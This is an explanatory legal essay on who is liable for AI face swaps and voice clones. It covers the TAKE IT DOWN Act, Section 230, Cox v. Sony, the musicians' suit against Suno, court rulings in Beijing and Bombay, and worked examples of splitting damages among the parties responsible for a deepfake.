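The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, covers only intimate images, whether real or AI-made. It makes publishing them without consent a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and victims can't use the Act to sue platforms for damages.

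A sexual face swap combines the face of the person imitated with the body of the performer. The person imitated can clearly use the Act. The performer may have more trouble because they have to be identifiable, though a tattoo or birthmark might be enough. A performer who agreed to the original film being public would have a weak claim even if they hate the new version. The Act's removal duty doesn't cover a converted voice alone or a false confession.

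For everything else, platforms rely heavily on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from most claims over what users post. That protection excludes intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The court that covers California limits the exclusion to federal rights. The court that covers Pennsylvania held in 2021 that Karen Hepp, a television presenter, could pursue a publicity claim against Facebook over the use of her photograph. The U.S. Senate text would settle the question for digital replicas by classifying the new right as intellectual property.

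In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on when a company is liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally. The Court sided with Cox, holding that knowing some customers infringe is not enough to make a company contributorily liable. The company must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which means that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

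Suppose a user uploads a studio's film clip to a face swapper without permission. After *Cox*, the studio would struggle to hold the software company liable for the user's copying just because the company knew such copying sometimes happened. A company that advertised its product as a way to put a new face on any Hollywood scene would face a much greater risk of liability. *Cox* doesn't protect a company from claims about its own copying, such as training a model on recordings without a licence.

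The decision also doesn't govern publicity rights, which are mostly state law, though judges may borrow its reasoning. Its approach to tools resembles that of the NO FAKES bill, since both depend on what a product is for and how the company sells it. The bill is much stricter with platforms, because they could be liable for ignoring one valid notice.

### The musicians' case against Suno

In August 2026 the singer-songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery began a proposed class action against Suno, the music generator behind "I Run". The case concerns publicity rights under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and Illinois's biometric data law, rather than copyright. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that 16 more musicians and estates joined on 24 November, including The Chicks and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón, bringing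 the number of named plaintiffs to 20.

The musicians object to Suno accepting their names as prompts. They say its latest model, v6, still does this, although Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music. According to the amended complaint, the name "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk with an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with Colón's own name in the lyrics. The musicians also argue that a licence from a record company to use its recordings doesn't include the right to use the artist's identity. That seems right in principle, for the same reason that a studio's rights in a film don't let it sell the right to use an actor's face.

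Suno argues that the prompt is the user's act, not its own, and that its software replaces artists' names with general descriptions of music, according to The Tokyo Ticker (2026) in *Your voice is not a genre*. It also argues that nobody owns a style. Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, reports Suno's argument that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech.

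The folk-punk example doesn't prove much, since plenty of musicians play the accordion and a fair description of Nicolay's music would lead the software to include one. The name in the lyrics is harder to explain if the software really replaces names with descriptions. The user did choose whom to imitate, but Suno decides whether typing a name has any effect, and it could refuse the prompt.

On 25 November, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the case "in light of the amended complaint". The order was procedural, as The Tokyo Ticker says. Suno had asked the court to dismiss a complaint that the musicians had since replaced, so it can make the same arguments against the new one. Houghton treats the order as the judge keeping the case alive, and the case does continue, but the judge has not decided whether a music generator uses an artist's identity when it responds to their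 name.

A win for the musicians would not resolve the dispute over "I Run". Harrison Walker says his prompt named nobody, so Smith would need to show that the voice was recognisably hers or that Suno had used her recordings unlawfully. In separate California lawsuits, the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights accuse Suno of copying the artists' voices and likenesses and seek hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

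### Courts in Beijing and Bombay

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court divided responsibility along a supply chain when it ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin, who had found an AI copy of their voice in an app. Yin had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software company that used them to build a text-to-speech voice. That voice reached the app through a cloud platform and a reseller.

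| Company | What it did | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Supplied Yin's recordings for AI use | Damages |
| Software company | Built the synthetic voice | Damages and an apology |
| Cloud platform | Sold the voice | Nothing |
| Reseller | Supplied it to the app's operator | Nothing |
| App operator | Offered it to the public | An apology, but no damages |

The damages were 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The court held that a person's right in their voice can extend to an AI copy if listeners can still identify the person, and that owning the copyright in a recording doesn't give someone the right to make such a copy. It found that the three companies that paid nothing had bought or carried the product without fault.

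This is a sensible way to divide the blame. The two companies that paid had Yin's recordings and could have asked for permission. The app's operator had to apologise because the public heard the voice in its product, but it didn't have to pay for a defect in the licence that it had no reason to suspect. Judge Oetken was less forgiving in the Lovo case, writing that customers who used the actors' cloned voices could themselves be liable under New York law.

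Yin's case concerned a text-to-speech clone. In July 2024, the Bombay High Court considered something closer to a hybrid recording in a lawsuit by the Indian film singer Arijit Singh against Codible Ventures and others. Some of the defendants offered AI tools that could turn another person's speech or singing into Singh's voice. Justice R. I. Chagla granted an interim order against them, reasoning that making such a tool available without a celebrity's permission violates their personality rights, the Indian equivalent of publicity rights.

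The judge thus held the supplier responsible for the tool itself, without waiting to see what each user did with it. The order came at an early stage, so it is a weaker precedent than a judgment after a full trial. It also leaves unclear how the law treats general-purpose converters. A site that lists "Arijit Singh" in its menu has chosen whom its customers will imitate, unlike a company that lets users upload any sample, and I would not read the order as banning voice conversion in general. The NO FAKES bill makes much the same distinction, based on whether a tool targets specifically identified people.

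### Splitting a loss of $200,000

Courts may also have to decide who pays when one of the responsible parties has no money. Suppose a small production company makes a video in which Ines Falk, a dentist, appears to admit that she reuses needles. An actor performs the confession, and software replaces his face and voice with hers. Falk's practice loses $200,000 before the video is exposed as fake. A court finds four parties at fault and assigns each a share of the liability.

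| Party | What it did wrong | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Planned the fake and published it | 60% | $120,000 |
| Provider | Kept serving the producer after two complaints about earlier fakes | 25% | $50,000 |
| Platform | Left the video up for three days after a valid notice | 10% | $20,000 |
| Performer | Saw a real dentist's name in the script and asked no questions | 5% | $10,000 |

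The provider then goes bankrupt and can pay nothing. If the law makes each party liable only for its own share, Falk recovers $150,000 and bears the other $50,000 herself. Under joint liability, she can demand the full $200,000 from any one of the other three, who then have to divide the cost among themselves. If they split the provider's share in proportion to their own fault, the producer pays $40,000 of it, the platform $6,667 and the performer $3,333.

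As a compromise, some American states make a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault is large enough. With a 50 per cent threshold, the producer would cover the whole gap.

| Who bears what | Separate shares | Joint liability, gap spread by fault | Joint liability above 50% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | $120,000 | $160,000 | $170,000 |
| Platform | $20,000 | $26,667 | $20,000 |
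| Performer | $10,000 | $13,333 | $10,000 |
| Falk | $50,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Falk can choose whom to pursue, which is a greater danger to the performer than the extra $3,333. If she collects the full $200,000 from him, he has to recover $186,667 from the producer and the platform, probably through another lawsuit at his own expense, and he bears the loss if they can't pay.

That could happen because a production company may have been set up for one project and own almost nothing. If it fails too, the platform and the performer must cover the whole loss. If they split it two to one, in line with their shares, the performer owes $66,667, more than six times what the court thought he deserved to pay. If the platform had removed the video promptly and owed nothing, he would be the only solvent defendant and could owe all $200,000. Falk probably couldn't collect that much from an actor,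 but the claim could still take the performer's savings or push him into a bad settlement.

The case for joint liability is that Falk did nothing wrong, while the performer did something wrong, even if it was small. If each party owed only its own share, two bankruptcies would leave her with $30,000. The 50 per cent threshold would give her no more, because the only party above it would be bankrupt. Joint liability is harsh on performers who were a little careless, but a performer who had no reason to suspect anything should have no share of the fault, so he would owe nothing under either rule.

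It makes sense to treat careless performers differently from willing ones. Someone who takes face-swapped video calls for a scam gang and understands the scheme has joined the whole fraud, and courts commonly hold people who plan a wrong together liable for all of it. Liability for only his own share seems fairer for an actor who didn't know about the fraud but should have asked more questions, even though this leaves some victims worse off.

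The NO FAKES bill would give a different result in Falk's case. The actor would owe nothing under the bill because he didn't publish the video. The provider would owe nothing either because it sold a general face swapper, so its bankruptcy wouldn't affect this claim. The producer would owe Falk's actual losses, and the platform would also be liable because it ignored a valid notice. The bill doesn't specify how defendants should split damages or what happens if one of them can't pay, so judges would have to decide. Falk might still bring a claim against the actor under state law, perhaps for defamation.

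A performer can reduce the risk before filming. In many contracts the producer promises to cover claims against the cast, but that promise is worth very little if the company has no money. The performer is better off asking for cover under the producer's liability insurance and for written proof of it. Insurers generally won't pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so the performer should also check that the policy still protects the cast if the producer turns out to have lied.
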